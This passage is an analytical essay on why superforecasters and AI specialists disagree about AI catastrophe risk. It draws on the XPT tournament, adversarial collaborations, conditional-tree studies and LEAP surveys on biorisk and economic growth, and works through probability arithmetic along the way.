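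Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring on short-run questions with known outcomes. They divided 1,500 members of the public into three groups of 500. They paid one group for being close to the truth, paid another for being close to superforecasters' answers, and gave the third no reward for accuracy. Both paid groups did better than the unpaid one, by about the same amount. So rewarding people for matching superforecasters can improve forecasts on subjects where superforecasters are known to be good. Whether it improves forecasts of extinction depends on whether superforecasters are good at those too.

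In the XPT, the people with the highest reciprocal scores gave lower estimates of risk. Hadshar compares the top fifth of each group with the whole group:

| AI risk by 2100 | All specialists | Top fifth of specialists (5 people) | All superforecasters | Top fifth of superforecasters (16 people) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 12% | 3% | 2.13% | 1.82% |
| Extinction | 3% | 0.24% | 0.38% | 0.088% |

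The five top-scoring specialists had a lower median forecast for extinction than the superforecasters as a whole. Anyone who already trusts superforecasters will find this striking, because the specialists with the best judgment seem to agree with them.

But five people are very few, and the score partly measures how familiar forecasters are with one another's views. Superforecasters and specialists were about equally good at predicting specialists' answers. Superforecasters scored higher overall because they were better at predicting one another, and they are a small community whose members have spent years discussing forecasts together.

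Worried people would also score badly for a simpler reason. Most people assume that others think somewhat as they do. Suppose Elena puts the risk of extinction by AI at 20% and guesses that the median specialist will say 10%, while Farid puts it at 0.5% and guesses 2%. The specialists' median turns out to be 3%, so Farid gets the better score. Elena was wrong about what specialists believe, which is no evidence about what AI will do. If they had been predicting the median of the safety leaders at the February 2026 summit, which was 25% for a somewhat broader outcome, Elena would have scored better. Elena's mistake seems to have occurred in the tournament, because Karger and colleagues found that people who were strongly worried about AI overestimated how worried others were.

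Forecasters with high reciprocal scores may still have better judgment in general. Hadshar mentions evidence that these scores correlate with accuracy on short-range questions, and knowing what other people think helps any forecaster. But nobody knows whether the correlation holds for forecasts about 2100, and it would be reckless to lower an estimate of extinction risk tenfold because of it.

Karger and colleagues use their results to make another argument against the worried forecasters. Strong believers in AI risk gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. People who look for evidence that confirms their views would do this, because they will never be held to account for a wild prediction about 2100. But someone who sincerely expects slow progress at first and explosive progress later would give the same forecasts. In the interview, Karger similarly notes that the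 start of an exponential curve is very hard to tell from a flat line.

### From months to decades

Superforecasters built their reputation on questions that resolved within about two years, but the XPT asked them about the next 78. Forecasters who expect most things to stay the same will beat excitable rivals over a few months, but over a lifetime this habit could lead them to underrate the kind of change that matters most. Tournament questions are also unusually tidy. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* objects that their clear definitions don't represent the messiness of real situations, where working out what to ask can be most of the task. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, superforecasters and experts did equally well overall on the XPT questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

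Not all good forecasters give low numbers. In a forum debate titled *Tetlock on low AI xrisk*, one side argues that everyone should revise their view of AI risk because superforecasters have beaten experts before. The other side replies that many excellent forecasters are more worried, and names Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record on relevant questions. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus also gave higher probabilities than the XPT's superforecasters, at 3.99% for an AI catastrophe by 2100 and 1.9% for AI killing more than 95% of humanity. Recruitment may, however, have made the superforecasters' median of 0.38% too high, because three of those Karger approached declined, saying the risks weren't real.

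Knowledge of AI is a more serious problem. Readers debating Hadshar's post pointed out that most people pick up a passable understanding of geopolitics from the news, but could not do the same for AI in 2022. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part and was more worried than most, found that many of the others saw recent progress as another round of hype. One of them thought it was a great mystery how an AI could ever understand cause and effect. McCluskey pointed to the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed a mathematics of causation, and the forecaster began to think the problem might be solvable. A low forecast that depends on such a gap in knowledge deserves little weight. If ignorance of safety research makes AI experts less worried, as Field suggests, it could do the same to generalists, who probably know even less about it.

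Superforecasters, however, had read the same surveys of AI researchers as everyone else and had months to question specialists on their own teams. The risk of extinction by AI also depends partly on how governments and armies would respond, what weapons would be available and whether people would hand over control to AI. A person who trains language models has no special knowledge of these things.

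The tournament's other AI questions suggest that ignorance of the technology explains only part of the gap. Specialists gave a median date of 2046 for an advanced AI system, defined by a long list of abilities, and superforecasters gave 2060. For when AI would have written three New York Times bestsellers, the dates were 2038 and 2050. These differences are modest for AI forecasting, where a change of wording can move a date by 69 years. The groups disagreed more about how such systems would affect the world. Specialists gave a 25% chance that the global economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, while superforecasters gave a 2% or 3% chance.

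## The case that the disagreement comes from worldview

Specialists and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament disagreed less about when advanced AI would arrive than about how it would affect the world. Different general views of how the world changes could produce this pattern. Forecasters who think societies absorb new technologies slowly, and react when one becomes dangerous, will give low numbers for both explosive growth and extinction, while those who think a more capable kind of mind usually displaces a less capable one will give high numbers for both. If this is the main source of disagreement, neither rewording the question nor teaching people more about AI will narrow it much.

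The Forecasting Research Institute tested this view and three rival explanations in April and May 2023 through an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together, usually with a moderator, to find out what evidence would change each side's mind. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the project, and *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025) is the later journal version.

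### Eleven sceptics and eleven concerned people

The organisers chose the participants for their disagreement. The 11 sceptics, nine superforecasters and two specialists, had all put the chance of extinction by AI below 1% in the tournament and explained their reasoning well. The 11 people in the concerned group were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject, and the organisers expected them to put the chance above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, recommended many of them.

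Everyone forecast the chance that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. This meant either human extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, humanity has fewer than a million people or an economy under $1 trillion a year.

| | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned group | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

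Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them attributed this to outside events rather than to the sceptics. GPT-4 had just come out, and governments and the public were taking AI risk more seriously than these three had expected.

A very low forecast may still be unsettled after weeks of thought. One sceptic started at 0.000001%, then estimated a 50% chance that events in the next seven years would change the forecast, almost certainly upwards. Someone who expects to raise a forecast should raise it now, so the sceptic multiplied it by ten, and later by about ten again.

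### Whether the two sides had listened

Critics of the tournament had suggested that its two groups failed to converge because they never properly engaged with each other. This project gave participants much more opportunity to do so. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it, and the median concerned participant spent 31 hours. Moderators ran about 35 one-hour video calls between members of opposite groups, and most of the sceptics attended question sessions with AI risk experts.

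At the end, participants listed the best arguments for each side, and the two groups' lists mostly matched. Both wrote that the sceptics' case rests on the difficulty of killing everyone and how little direct evidence supports the danger. They also agreed that the concerned group's case rests on rapid progress, the difficulty of controlling AI and the weakness of base rates for unprecedented events.

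However, a reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the sceptics had left out the first argument on the concerned group's list, that many things must go right for humanity to survive. Some participants also complained that the other side had misunderstood them. Rosenberg and colleagues describe their evidence against the poor-engagement hypothesis as "moderate" in one place and "strong" in another, and "moderate" seems right. The evidence is also lopsided, because the sceptics put in more hours and were assigned reading that argued for AI risk. The project shows that sceptics can study that case at length and remain unconvinced, but it provides less evidence about how an equally long course in scepticism would affect the concerned group.

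Small changes of mind are common in adversarial collaborations like this one. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars whether such work had shifted their own or their opponent's beliefs. About 34% reported a shift, 24% reported none and 41% said it was complicated.

### How a crux is scored

The two groups might also disagree about 2100 because they expect different things in the next few years. To test this, participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change a person's forecast on a larger question. They turned the best into forecasting questions, nearly all of which resolve by 2030. For each, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if it happened.

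One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The median concerned participant thought this 25% likely and the median sceptic 1%. That difference does not explain the gap over catastrophe, because the groups still disagreed when told to assume that the event had happened. Under that assumption, the concerned group put the risk of catastrophe at 25% and the sceptics put it at 1%.

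A good crux should bring two people's forecasts closer together. The organisers scored each question for each of the 121 pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant. Blake and Yael (the report's names for them) were the pair with the median score on the METR question.

| | Blake, a sceptic | Yael, concerned | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
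| Chance of the METR finding | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk if the finding is made | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Risk if it is not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

The finding would push them further apart, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly at all. No finding would bring them closer. To weigh the two outcomes, the scoring needs a single probability for the finding. It uses the geometric mean of Blake's and Yael's odds, which comes to about 22%:

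Expected gap = 0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 ≈ 21.6 points

That is about one point less than the present gap. Rosenberg and colleagues report a reduction of 1.2 points. They measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale, where it shrinks by 5.35%, and then take 5.35% of the 22.7-point gap. Either way, about 95% of the disagreement would remain after learning the answer to one of the best questions in the study.

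The result is small partly because a consistent forecaster's possible future forecasts, weighted by how likely the forecaster thinks each is, must average out to the present one. If Blake had shared Yael's 31.5% for the METR finding, the expected gap in points would not have shrunk. A crux closes such a gap only when two people disagree about whether the event will happen but agree about what the risk would be in either case. In an invented example in the report, Alice puts extinction at 1% and Bob at 40%. Both would say 90% if AI transforms the economy by 2030 and less than 1% if it doesn't, but Alice thinks that transformation is 1% likely and Bob thinks it is 44% likely. Finding out whether it happens would remove nearly all their disagreement.

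A very low forecast also limits how much any one question can be expected to change it. To be consistent, someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can see at most a 10% chance of ever raising that forecast to 1%. The study also tested its questions one at a time, so it can't show how far people would move if several surprises came together. It gives good evidence that no single near-term question it tested explains most of the gap, but weaker evidence that near-term expectations as a whole don't.

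Some answers would widen the disagreement. One question was whether at least three of five named researchers in AI alignment (the effort to make AI pursue the goals people intend) would halve their risk estimates by 2030. If they did, the concerned group's median would fall to 6%, while seven of the nine sceptics who answered would not change their forecasts.

### Agreement over a thousand years

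The groups were much closer when the questions covered a longer period and more kinds of harm. The table gives median forecasts. "Powerful AI" means AI that outperforms people at thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. "Severe harm" covers extinction, the loss of half the population, and a fall in typical well-being to below 4 on a 10-point scale.

| | Sceptics | Concerned group |
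|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI kills more than 60% of people by 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| Severe harm from AI before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| Severe harm from AI, 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| Severe harm from AI, 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Severe harm from AI at any time in the next 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year by which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

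These forecasts support the hypothesis that the groups have different long-term expectations. Both expected powerful AI this century, but the sceptics expected centuries to pass before it takes over from humans, if it ever does (three of the 11 answered "never"). They argued that a long tail of important tasks will still need people, as with self-driving cars. They also expected physical skills to lag behind mental ones and thought society might choose not to deploy the most powerful systems. The concerned group expected AI to speed up its own development and thought it would not need robots, since it could act through people and computers.

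The two groups agree less than the 30% and 40% suggest, because they have different harms in mind. For the period up to 2100, the sceptics' medians add up to about 0.06% for three routes to extinction and 6.5% for a collapse in well-being. The concerned group's add up to 15.5% and 3%. Adding medians is crude, but the contrast is too large for that to matter. Also, no one has shown skill at forecasting the next thousand years.

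Forecasters agreed more in practice than their median forecasts of catastrophe suggest. Several sceptics called their own forecasts worryingly high. One argued that a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity calls for the same policy response as a 25% chance.

### Which outcome needs explaining

The fourth hypothesis was that the groups' differences extend beyond AI. The sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly and rarely as theories predict, and they thought many things would have to go wrong for humanity to go extinct. The concerned group tended to start from the many species that died out after humans arrived, and they saw humanity's survival as depending on many things going right.

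A forecast can depend on whether the forecaster lists the steps needed for extinction or those needed for survival. If extinction requires five things to go wrong, each with a 30% chance given the ones before it, the risk is 0.3^5, or about 0.2%. If survival requires five things to go right, each with an 80% chance, again given the ones before it, humanity survives with probability 0.8^5, or about 33%, so the risk is about 67%. The arithmetic is correct in both cases, and none of the individual probabilities looks extreme.

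Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The sceptics thought it was the claim that AI would end a species that has lasted hundreds of thousands of years, while many in the concerned group thought it was the claim that humans would go on living safely beside something much smarter than themselves.

The groups also trusted different people. Among the questions resolving by 2030, the most informative for the sceptics was whether superforecasters would become more worried, and for the concerned group, whether the alignment researchers would become less worried. Participants seem to have assumed that if people who reason well changed their minds, there must be a good reason, and each side thought its own people reasoned better. They probably weren't planning to copy their peers.

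### Conditional trees

In a related project, the same institute looked for better cruxes by interviewing three superforecasters and 21 specialists in AI and existential risk (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024, *Conditional Trees*). Each person first estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named events before then that would change that estimate a lot. A typical tree had one event by 2030, another by 2050 and a third by 2070, and each forecast assumed that the earlier events had happened.

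The team turned the interviews into 75 precise questions and scored them by value of information, which measures how much a person can expect to learn about the larger question from the answer. Let *p* be the person's present forecast of extinction and *q* the forecast after hearing the answer. The gain from moving from *p* to *q* is

D(*q*, *p*) = *q* log(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) log((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*))

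The value of information is the average of this gain over the two possible answers, weighted by how likely the person thinks each one is.

Gita, an invented forecaster, puts the chance of extinction from AI at 10%. Gita thinks a certain warning sign has a 20% chance of appearing by 2030, and would move to 30% if it appeared and to 5% if it did not. With logarithms to base 10, the gains from these two updates are 0.067 and 0.007, so the value of information is 0.2 × 0.067 + 0.8 × 0.007, or about 0.019. Knowing whether AI will cause extinction would be worth 0.141 to Gita, so the question provides about 14% of the most that any question could. A sign that would take Gita to 90%, but has only a 1% chance of appearing, would provide less than 6%. The measure is higher for events that are both revealing and reasonably likely.

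Thirteen questions passed a first screening, and eight superforecasters spent about 20 minutes on each. They found the interview questions that resolve by 2030 nine times as informative, on average, as popular AI questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold (p = 0.025). The most informative question in the whole set was about AI causing large-scale deaths and governments failing to respond effectively. It provided 6.3% of the maximum possible information, compared with 0.28% for the best popular question, so even the best question would not settle the argument.

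Specialists and superforecasters agreed on which question for 2030 was most informative: whether AI systems would shut many people out of ordinary life, for instance by freezing the assets of 1% of a country's population for over a year. If this happened, the superforecasters' average risk estimate would rise about 13-fold, from 0.25% to a little over 3%, and the specialists' would roughly double, from 17% to 32%. Whether evidence brings forecasters together can depend on how the gap between them is measured. Here the ratio would shrink from 67-fold to about tenfold, but the difference would grow from under 17 percentage points to nearly 29.

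The study adds less independent support for the worldview explanation than a second project normally would. All eight superforecasters had already taken part in the adversarial collaboration, and only four to six specialists rated each question. McCaslin and colleagues also warn that one person's strong opinion often raised a question's ranking. They asked colleagues who knew the concerned specialists well to predict which questions those specialists would value, but the predictions were poor. A question picked at random from the low-rated ones came second among the specialists' choices for 2030. Either the specialists' thinking is hard to imitate even for people who know them, or the rankings are mostly noise.

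### Whether "worldview" explains anything

The adversarial collaboration measured engagement, short-term expectations and long-term expectations, but had no separate measure of worldview. Rosenberg and colleagues inferred its role from what participants wrote and from how much disagreement the other hypotheses left unexplained, and they say a detailed analysis was beyond the project's scope. "Worldview" may therefore be only a label for that unexplained disagreement.

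According to a theorem by the mathematician Robert Aumann, as summarized in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, rational people who start from the same prior probabilities, and who all know one another's final probabilities, cannot disagree. So if the participants were rational and knew one another's real forecasts but still disagreed, they must have started with different priors. Calling those priors a worldview adds nothing unless the worldview also predicts what the same people will say about something else.

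Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary raised the same problem. One pointed out that the concerned group's reliance on long theoretical arguments counts as a worldview only if the group also argues this way about other subjects. If it does so only about AI, it may be special pleading. Another suggested that anyone who predicts a break with history has to offer a theory, because the historical record favours the other side. The disagreement would then cause the difference in style of argument, rather than result from it.

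In the 2022 tournament, forecasters who gave high estimates of AI risk also tended to give high estimates of nuclear and biological risk. This points to a general difference between forecasters, but that difference could still come from a habit of using higher numbers or from the kind of person who chooses to work on existential risk.

The collaboration can't separate worldview from field either. Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters, and all 11 people in the concerned group were specialists. The other two sceptics were specialists, but that is too few to compare people from the same field who held different views. The organisers also picked people from opposite ends of the range of opinion, so the gap between the groups doesn't show how divided specialists or forecasters are in general.

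The forecasts were also unstable. Participants twice estimated the risk of existential catastrophe if AI caused two disasters by 2030, the second worse than the first. The concerned group's median was 37% after about ten minutes' thought, but 17% after about an hour on a more detailed version, which is lower than the same group's forecast without any disasters. Because the disasters raised the group's forecast the first time and lowered it the second, some of what looks like a deep difference in worldview may be error in the answers.

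A better test would measure worldview before anyone mentions AI. Researchers could ask a few hundred people from several fields how quickly past technologies changed society, how well governments respond to new dangers and how far they trust long chains of reasoning. If, among people in the same field, the answers predicted forecasts of AI risk better than knowledge of AI did, worldview would be a real explanation for the disagreement. That explanation might not always hold, since experts and superforecasters on the institute's later panel have both revised their AI timelines.

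## Whether narrower and conditional questions bring forecasts together

Two people who give different odds of an "AI catastrophe" may be picturing different events. If so, their forecasts should move closer together when the question specifies a smaller harm, a single danger such as disease, or a condition such as rapid progress by 2030. If they disagree because their worldviews differ, a more precise question should help much less.

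### Smaller harms

In May and June 2026, LEAP's organisers asked the panel about harms of very different sizes. The smallest was an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports median forecasts for this event of 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public.

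In the XPT, specialists gave an AI catastrophe almost six times the probability that superforecasters did, but here the superforecasters gave the higher probability. The most likely reason is the low threshold. Superforecasters tend to start from base rates, and accidents that kill 50 people are common. By 2050, AI will probably help run many of the systems where they happen. Panelists most often expected the harm to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, followed by military systems. Someone can expect harm from any of these without believing that AI could kill a tenth of humanity.

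The public's 35% is half the superforecasters' number. In the institute's earlier survey, college graduates put the chance of human extinction caused by AI at 2%, about five times the superforecasters' 0.38%. The surveys sampled different people years apart, but the comparison suggests that the public's answers depend less on the size of the disaster than the superforecasters' do.

Experts and superforecasters also agreed on timing. Assuming that the event happens at all, both groups gave a 25% chance that it happens by 2031 and a 50% chance that it happens by 2035. Experts gave a 62% chance that it ever happens, so their overall chance that it happens by 2035 is roughly 0.62 × 0.50, or 31%.

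*Prioritizing risks from AI* reports much gloomier forecasts from a study with a similar financial threshold. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer in rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. The 272 participants considered 24 types of AI risk and gave 18 of them more than a 10% chance each of causing a catastrophe within five years. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or "civilizational-scale intangible impacts". If the 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be above 1 − 0.9^18, or about 85%. LEAP's experts gave the event they were asked about a roughly 16% chance by 2031, even though 50 deaths would be enough for it to count.

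The risks surely overlap, so 85% is too high, and intangible impacts don't count towards LEAP's question. But people who judge two dozen dangers one at a time probably don't keep track of what their answers add up to, so asking about each danger separately may itself have raised the total.

Precise questions can also miss events that most people would think they cover. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension didn't count because Anthropic had already released them.

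Forecasters who give similar numbers for different reasons could easily disagree on the next question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that in an earlier LEAP wave, experts and superforecasters forecast similar levels of progress on most questions, and where they differed, experts tended to expect more. Their written explanations still showed deep disagreements. Some panelists thought the boom in data centers was a bubble, while others expected AI agents to bring companies large increases in revenue without more staff.

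### What a condition does

For the largest harm, an AI catastrophe, LEAP kept the XPT's threshold of 10% of the world's people. Panelists estimated its probability under both the slow and the rapid scenario for progress by 2030. The institute's summary gives the medians for experts:

| AI catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
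| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The two estimates for 2100 are for different scenarios, so one person can consistently believe both, and the fivefold difference between them isn't a framing effect. Giving the same estimate for both would imply that the pace of progress doesn't affect the risk, which few people believe.

A conditional question can still produce a framing effect. If panelists saw the two scenarios side by side, some may have felt that their answers ought to differ. The cybercrime forecasts give a possible hint of this. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in losses to the FBI in 2025, and the median expert forecast the following totals:

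| Year | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion |
| 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion |
| 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

The forecasts for 2026 already differ by $6 billion, although the year was almost half over when the experts answered. This may be reasonable, because a world on course for rapid progress by 2030 might already look different in 2026. It could also mean that the experts exaggerated the difference to fit the scenarios. Reported losses roughly doubled between 2022 and 2025. At that pace they would reach about $85 billion in 2031, so even the median forecast for rapid progress implies slower growth. However, the experts gave a one-in-four chance of losses of at least $93 billion if progress is rapid.

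The gap between the scenarios also doesn't measure how much risk a government would remove by slowing AI down. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) use similar scenarios in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* and warn that worlds with rapid progress probably differ from slow ones in other ways too. The condition also covers progress only until 2030, so the 2% for a slow world includes the danger from any breakthrough after that.

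### From conditional forecasts to an overall forecast

People can agree completely about each scenario and still give different overall forecasts, because they disagree about which scenario is coming. The law of total probability shows by how much. With *C* for an AI catastrophe by 2100,

P(*C*) = P(*C* | slow) × P(slow) + P(*C* | moderate) × P(moderate) + P(*C* | rapid) × P(rapid)

Suppose that two invented forecasters, Hana and Ivan, both accept the experts' forecasts of 2% under slow progress and 10% under rapid progress, and both forecast 4% under moderate progress. Hana gives slow progress a 60% chance, moderate progress 30% and rapid progress 10%. Ivan gives them 10%, 30% and 60%.

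Hana: 0.6 × 2% + 0.3 × 4% + 0.1 × 10% = 3.4%

Ivan: 0.1 × 2% + 0.3 × 4% + 0.6 × 10% = 7.4%

Ivan's forecast is more than twice Hana's, although they agree about what AI would do in every case. This effect is limited, because an average of these three numbers can't be below 2% or above 10%. If everyone accepted these numbers, different expectations about progress by 2030 could make one person's forecast at most five times another's.

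In the XPT, the specialists' median probability of an AI catastrophe was 5.6 times the superforecasters', which is above this limit. The two groups' expectations about AI progress are also much closer than Hana's and Ivan's. Karger and colleagues report that in February 2026, LEAP's experts gave rapid progress a median probability of 20% and its superforecasters gave it 15%. With the numbers above, moving five percentage points of probability from moderate to rapid progress adds only 0.3 percentage points to the risk. The XPT asked different people in 2022, and their views of progress after 2030 may have differed more. Still, expectations about the next few years seem unlikely to explain the XPT gap.

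The formula holds for each consistent person, but it need not hold for a group's medians. The LEAP experts' median probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid progress were 23.7%, 50.2% and 20.0%, which add up to 93.9%, although each person's three probabilities should add up to 100%. The error can be much larger when medians are multiplied. Here are three more invented forecasters, who all think that there is no risk unless progress is rapid:

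| | Chance of rapid progress | Risk if progress is rapid | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jonas | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Kim | 20% | 50% | 10% |
| Leila | 90% | 10% | 9% |
| Median | 20% | 10% | 9% |

Multiplying the first two medians gives 2%, but the median overall risk is 9%. An analyst who wants the group's overall forecast should therefore ask for it directly or calculate each person's overall forecast before taking the median.

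The institute correctly estimated AI's share of all catastrophic risk by dividing each respondent's forecast for AI by the same person's forecast for any cause, then taking the median of those shares. The median expert attributed about 67% of the risk to AI if progress is rapid and about 30% if it is slow. Those who gave AI a high share argued that it is becoming so involved in other dangers that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. Some of the disagreement is therefore about what counts as an AI catastrophe, and specifying the pace of progress does not resolve that.

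### Biological and cyber risk

Many people believe that specialists and superforecasters disagree about AI takeover but roughly agree about more familiar dangers, such as disease and cybercrime. The best evidence for this is a study of how language models might affect biological risk.

Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) recruited 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters for *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. Participants estimated the chance that humans would accidentally or deliberately cause an epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 100,000 people. They then re-estimated it for 13 scenarios in which language models had acquired a new ability.

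In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert forecast rose from 0.3% to 1.5% on the assumption that AI could match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments. In a scenario where AI let half of non-experts do one kind of dangerous laboratory work, the median was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies also made their models harder to misuse and firms that sell synthetic genetic material had to screen their customers and orders. By these forecasts, the two safeguards would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk. The paper describes the superforecasters' results as similar.

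*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, which estimates deaths from epidemics started by lone attackers, offers weaker support. Six specialists and five superforecasters reviewed the report and gave similar medians, with a lot of uncertainty. But they all reviewed the same analysis, which could have made their answers more similar.

The XPT's forecasts contradict the claim. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* gives the medians for a genetically engineered pathogen killing more than 1% of the world's people:

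| By | Superforecasters | Specialists | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.25% | 1.22% | 4.9 |
| 2050 | 1.5% | 8% | 5.3 |
| 2100 | 4% | 10.25% | 2.6 |

Only 14 biosecurity experts made up this group of specialists, so their medians are imprecise. They also never had the chance to debate these questions with the superforecasters. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* explains that the organisers feared that discussing how a pathogen could cause a catastrophe might spread dangerous information. The organisers therefore asked these questions only in surveys before and after the tournament and didn't ask anyone to explain their answers.

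The groups may have been closer in 2025 because the question covered a single year and a much smaller disaster, or because the organisers recruited different specialists. Many of the XPT's specialists had contact with the effective altruism movement, while the 2025 experts included faculty from leading molecular biology labs. Because the question and the specialists both changed, neither study shows that a narrower question produces agreement.

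A later study suggests that narrower questions often don't bring forecasts together. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the result of an experiment in which 153 novices had eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks. Half the novices, chosen at random, could use only the internet, and the rest could also use language models. The forecasters were asked what share of the novices with language models would finish the three main tasks. Even on this narrow question, the median virologist said 40% and the median superforecaster 16%. The gap is uncertain because there were so few forecasters in each group, but the results don't show that the groups agreed.

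The same forecasters gave a median probability of 0.3% for a major human-caused outbreak in 2028. The middle half of their answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. Two groups can easily have similar medians when forecasts within each vary this widely.

The forecasters then learned that language models had not measurably helped the novices. Of the 65 who answered a second survey, 26 lowered their outbreak forecast, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell to 0.2%. When Parry and colleagues asked how the risk would change after various results from a repeat of the experiment, the forecasts covered a much narrower range than before. But the forecasters had also seen one another's answers, so some may simply have moved towards the group.

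Forecasters also may not follow their conditional forecasts once the condition is met. By the time Williams and colleagues published, OpenAI's o3 model had already matched the top virologists on the test in question. Taken at face value, the experts' forecasts implied that the 2028 risk was now 1.5%. Yet the forecasters in the later survey said 0.3%, even though their question also counted outbreaks that do $1 trillion in damage. They were mostly different people, and some may not have heard about o3. Another likely reason is that the earlier experts, asked to imagine AI that matched virologists, pictured a much more powerful system than o3.

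The claim that the groups agree about cyber risk has almost no support. The LEAP summary gives only the experts' median forecasts for cybercrime. The closest comparison is the question about 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, where cyberattacks were one of the causes panelists most often expected. Similar forecasts on that question don't show that the groups agree about cyberattacks in particular.

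### Economic growth, with and without rapid progress

The study by Karger and colleagues is the best test of whether conditional questions bring groups' forecasts closer together, because respondents gave an overall forecast, a forecast for each scenario and each scenario's probability. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the team surveyed 69 economists, 27 people from AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. The survey took about eight hours on average, and only about 3% of the invited experts finished it. The economists who finished were younger and less cited than those invited, but reweighting their answers by experience and region made little difference.

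Most of the analysis combines the two AI groups. The table gives medians, and growth is the annual average for 2045 to 2049. The labor force figure is the share of adults working or looking for work, about 62% today.

| | Economists | AI industry and policy | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of rapid progress by 2030 | 10% | 15% | 10% | 19% |
| Growth, overall forecast | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
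| Growth if progress is rapid | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% | 4.5% |
| Labor force in 2050, overall forecast | 58.3% | 60% | 58.2% | 60% |
| Labor force in 2050 if progress is rapid | 55% | 54% | 54.6% | 57.7% |

The overall growth forecasts span half a percentage point, while the forecasts for rapid progress span 1.8 points. At 3.5% growth an economy doubles in about 20 years, and at 5.3% in a little over 13. Asking about rapid progress separately reveals this disagreement. It barely affects the overall forecasts because most people think rapid progress is unlikely.

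The result was even clearer when LEAP's panel answered a shorter version of the survey in February 2026. The median economist, the median computer scientist and the median AI industry or policy professional all forecast 3.0% growth for the late 2040s. Assuming rapid progress, they forecast 4.0%, 5.5% and 6.0% respectively.

The groups' overall forecasts may have been close partly because of the survey's design. The forecasting page prominently displayed past data, including recent growth of 2.4%, and the four groups' median forecasts for growth up to 2030 were all 2.4% or 2.5%. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that people may have stayed too close to those figures. No historical data describe an economy with superhuman AI, so respondents had to rely more on their own ideas when forecasting growth in the rapid scenario.

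Forecasts differed more within each group than between the groups' averages. The middle half of the AI professionals' forecasts for growth under rapid progress ran from 3.1% to 10%. The groups also differed on policy despite their similar forecasts. Only 14% of economists supported a government job guarantee, compared with 57% of the public.

### Disagreement about progress or about its effects

When two people forecast different growth rates, they may disagree about how fast AI will improve or about what better AI would do to the economy. Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that most of the disagreement is about AI progress. Karger and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion with a variance decomposition, which divides the spread of possible outcomes among its sources.

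These two invented pairs show the difference:

| | Chance of rapid progress | Growth if rapid | Growth otherwise | Expected growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mia | 75% | 6% | 2% | 5% |
| Noor | 25% | 6% | 2% | 3% |
| Omar | 50% | 8% | 2% | 5% |
| Petra | 50% | 4% | 2% | 3% |

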